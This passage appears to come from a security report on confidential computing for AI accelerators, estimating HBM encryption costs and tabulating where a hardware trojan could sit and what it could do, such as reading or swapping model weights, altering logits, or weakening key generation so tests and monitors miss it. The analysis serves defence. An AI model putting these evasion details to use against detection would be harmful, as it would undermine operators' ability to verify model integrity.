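HBM is left unencrypted mainly because it sits inside the package, where an outsider can't easily tap the wires. *CloakLM* also calls the overhead of encryption prohibitive. A rough estimate suggests that power would be a bigger problem than chip area. The fastest AES engine that Xuan and colleagues list has 78,800 gates and encrypts 16 bytes per clock tick. At 2 GHz, keeping up with Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 TB a second would take about 690 of these engines. They would use less than 0.1% of the GPU's transistors, but at the listed 165 picojoules per 16 bytes, they would draw about 230 watts. A modern manufacturing process would probably lower that power draw considerably.

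NVIDIA has extended the protected area with each generation. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a Rubin system that protects 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them, and claims up to 98% of normal performance. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, notes that NVIDIA publishes too little about the design for a full evaluation. The study found that the contents of messages between the driver and the GPU were encrypted, but information about the message queue was not.

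### Trojans inside the trusted chip

All these designs assume that the accelerator itself can be trusted. Hua and colleagues state in the GuardNN paper that a trusted manufacturer must design and make the chip. If the chip contains a trojan, the protection depends on which side of the encryption engine the trojan is on. The table assumes a design with both encryption and authentication tags.

| Trojan's location | What it could still do |
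|---|---|
| Memory stack, or a controller that receives only encrypted data | Record addresses, or corrupt data and make the check fail |
| Circuit that loads weights after decryption | Read or replace weights |
| Arithmetic or output circuits | Change running sums, activations or logits |
| Key store | Leak the keys or make them easy to guess |
| Encryption engine | Leak the keys, repeat pads or accept false tags |

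MGX encrypts data before it reaches the memory controller, so Zhao and colleagues' trojan in the controller would handle only encrypted data. If it set activations to zero, their tags would no longer match, so it could stop the chip but not corrupt its outputs undetected. On an H100, confidential computing would not stop this trojan, or one that a memory supplier hid in the HBM stack, because the weights and activations in HBM are unencrypted. Keeping the memory inside the package stops someone from tapping the wires later, but it doesn't protect against a stack that was malicious when it arrived.

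The trusted side needs fully decrypted weights and inputs to run a model, because methods of computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025). HAMLOCK's change to the logits would therefore still work, and so would Warnecke and colleagues' weight swap if the chip decrypted the weights before the swap.

A trojan in the key store could be particularly hard to notice. If it limited the random number generator to a million possible keys, the encrypted data would still look random and every tag would match, but an attacker who copied the memory could try all the keys in seconds. Testing the AES circuit by loading a known key and comparing its output with software would not reveal the fault, because the test bypasses the key generator. An ordinary test with random false tags would also miss an encryption engine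 that accepted one secret tag value for any data, since the engine would still reject the false tags.

The signed proof of identity can expose a counterfeit chip that someone substituted during packaging or shipping, since the counterfeit would lack the manufacturer's key. But a chip made from an altered design would receive a genuine key and pass the check. GuardNN's signed record would show which weights and instructions the chip received, but not whether it multiplied correctly.

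Confidential computing can make a trojan harder to find. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators that turn off debugging features and performance counters while they handle private data. Monitors such as ShadowScope rely on those counters. An operator could test the GPU with confidential mode off, but would have fewer ways to detect a trojan that activated once the GPU was in service.
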